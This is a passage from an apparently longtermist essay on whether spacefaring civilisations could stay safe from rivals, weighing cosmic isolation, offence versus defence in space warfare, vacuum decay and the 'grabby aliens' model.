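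The expansion of the universe may eventually separate groups of galaxies permanently. Assadi cites a 2021 paper on this by the philosopher Toby Ord. Gravity holds each small group together, but the space between groups keeps growing. In tens of billions of years, it will be growing so fast that light sent from one group will never reach another. No group will then be able to attack, trade with or inspect the others, so a failure in one can't spread. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point, and that most of the lives ever lived might come afterwards.

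This isolation would end competition between groups of galaxies, but not within them. The Milky Way and Andromeda, for example, belong to the same group and will stay within reach of each other. Isolation would also come long after colonists had claimed most of what they could reach, so it would protect whoever held each group at the time, including Locusts.

### Would attackers or defenders win?

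Before that separation, a community's safety would depend on how many resources it needed to defend what it held. Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. Destroying an oasis with long-range weapons might take few enough resources to be feasible, but the attacker wouldn't gain what the oasis held.

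Invaders have to stop when they arrive. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that machinery at home can accelerate a ship, but the ship must carry its own fuel for braking. If nine tenths of its launch mass is braking fuel, an attacker has to accelerate 10,000 tonnes to deliver 1,000. A projectile meant to hit its target at nearly the speed of light needs no braking fuel.

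Defenders might deflect a projectile by heating one side of it with a laser, so that the vaporising surface pushes it off course. A projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light takes about 4,000 seconds to cover one light-hour. The light that reveals it takes 3,600 seconds, so defenders who first see it one light-hour away have only 400 seconds left. To get 4,000 seconds of warning, they would have to detect it ten light-hours away, or about 110 light-hours away if it were travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

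Lasers give attackers a faster weapon. Beren Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* describes enormous arrays, powered by structures that capture most of a star's output, that could focus a beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. The beam would arrive without warning because no signal can travel faster than light. But the attacker would have to aim using old information. If the galaxies were a million light-years apart, the target would have had 2 million years to move between emitting the light that revealed its position and being hit. Small habitats that changed their orbits unpredictably would be very hard to hit.

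*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of Millidge's essay, concludes that his overall conclusion may hold even though several steps in his argument fail. For example, he suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would bend light around it and focus some of an incoming beam on the space behind it.

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, because space is so large and attackers have so far to travel. He concluded that leaving Locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. He also raised a serious doubt, which is that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge, so defenders would have to give them up even if nobody attacked. Carlsmith said he was no expert on the physics and was surprised by how confident other people were. If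 defence is weak, he expects arms races that Locusts would have no wish to end.

Some weapons might destroy far more than their target. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would change the basic state of empty space and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The same commenter guessed a 40% chance that agents could cause it, while Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% from Damon Binder. The commenter excluded it from his judgement about defence because nobody would gain resources from it. That makes sense for predicting conquest, but an agent that could cause vacuum decay could still threaten to, and no local defence would protect anyone if it did.

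Defence is probably harder near Earth. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that advances in weapons and in moving and tracking spacecraft favour attackers there. Early colonists inside the solar system would get little protection from distance, but they would be close enough to police one another, since signals between them would take hours at most.

Even a perfect defence would protect only what someone already held. If the first to arrive could keep a star system forever, colonists would have a stronger reason to burn resources for speed. The 20% estimate leaves out this waste, so it is probably too low unless fast travel uses up little of what the colonists find. Another commenter on the talk warned that a race to arrive first could disadvantage people who want to think carefully before launching.

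### Rivals that evolved elsewhere

No pact on Earth could have included alien civilisations or prevented them from emerging. When asked at a talk, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation that had restrained competition to protect its values would lose, or get caught in a wasteful arms race, if it met a fully grown civilisation devoted to power. Hanson says the same of a world government that bans expansion, but thinks its leaders might give little weight to a meeting perhaps a billion years away.

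That date comes from the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson helped to develop. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021) starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life requires several unlikely steps in sequence, the chance that a planet has completed them rises steeply with time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is roughly a million times as likely to complete them. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so we might expect most civilisations to appear much later than ours.

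According to the model, any civilisation that appears must appear early, because expanding civilisations will later have taken the available space. If these civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, the light from their territory reaches us only shortly before they do, which would explain why we haven't seen them. In this model, they already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

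Carlsmith finds it more natural to suppose that life is extremely rare and the universe very large, and he wouldn't be surprised if nobody were within reach. He calls the model's reasoning "very fancy" and his own "very unfancy", and admits he could be wrong. His doubt is reasonable, because the estimate treats the date of a single civilisation, ours, as typical of those that expand. If advanced life can't arise around the longest-lived stars, humans may not be early at all, and there is less earliness to explain.

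If there are aliens within reach, a pact with them would be much harder to make than one on Earth. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out that the parties would share no history or biology, and perhaps few values. It concludes that aliens would strengthen the case for expanding quickly, since a small, cautious civilisation might have no influence over what the others did. Assadi mentions Lukas Finnveden's related point that the problem of controlling competition would return every time civilisations from different planets met. One government or pact on Earth could therefore solve it only until the first meeting.

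Restraint could be temporary, though, and a civilisation that only delayed its expansion would lose little territory to distant rivals. Suppose two civilisations a billion light-years apart both expand at almost the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they meet halfway if they start together. If one waits a million years to work out an agreement among its own members, the border moves half a million light-years closer to it, so it loses only 0.1% of the distance it would otherwise have covered. But if a defector from its own planet launches equally fast probes one year before everyone else, those probes will reach every star first.
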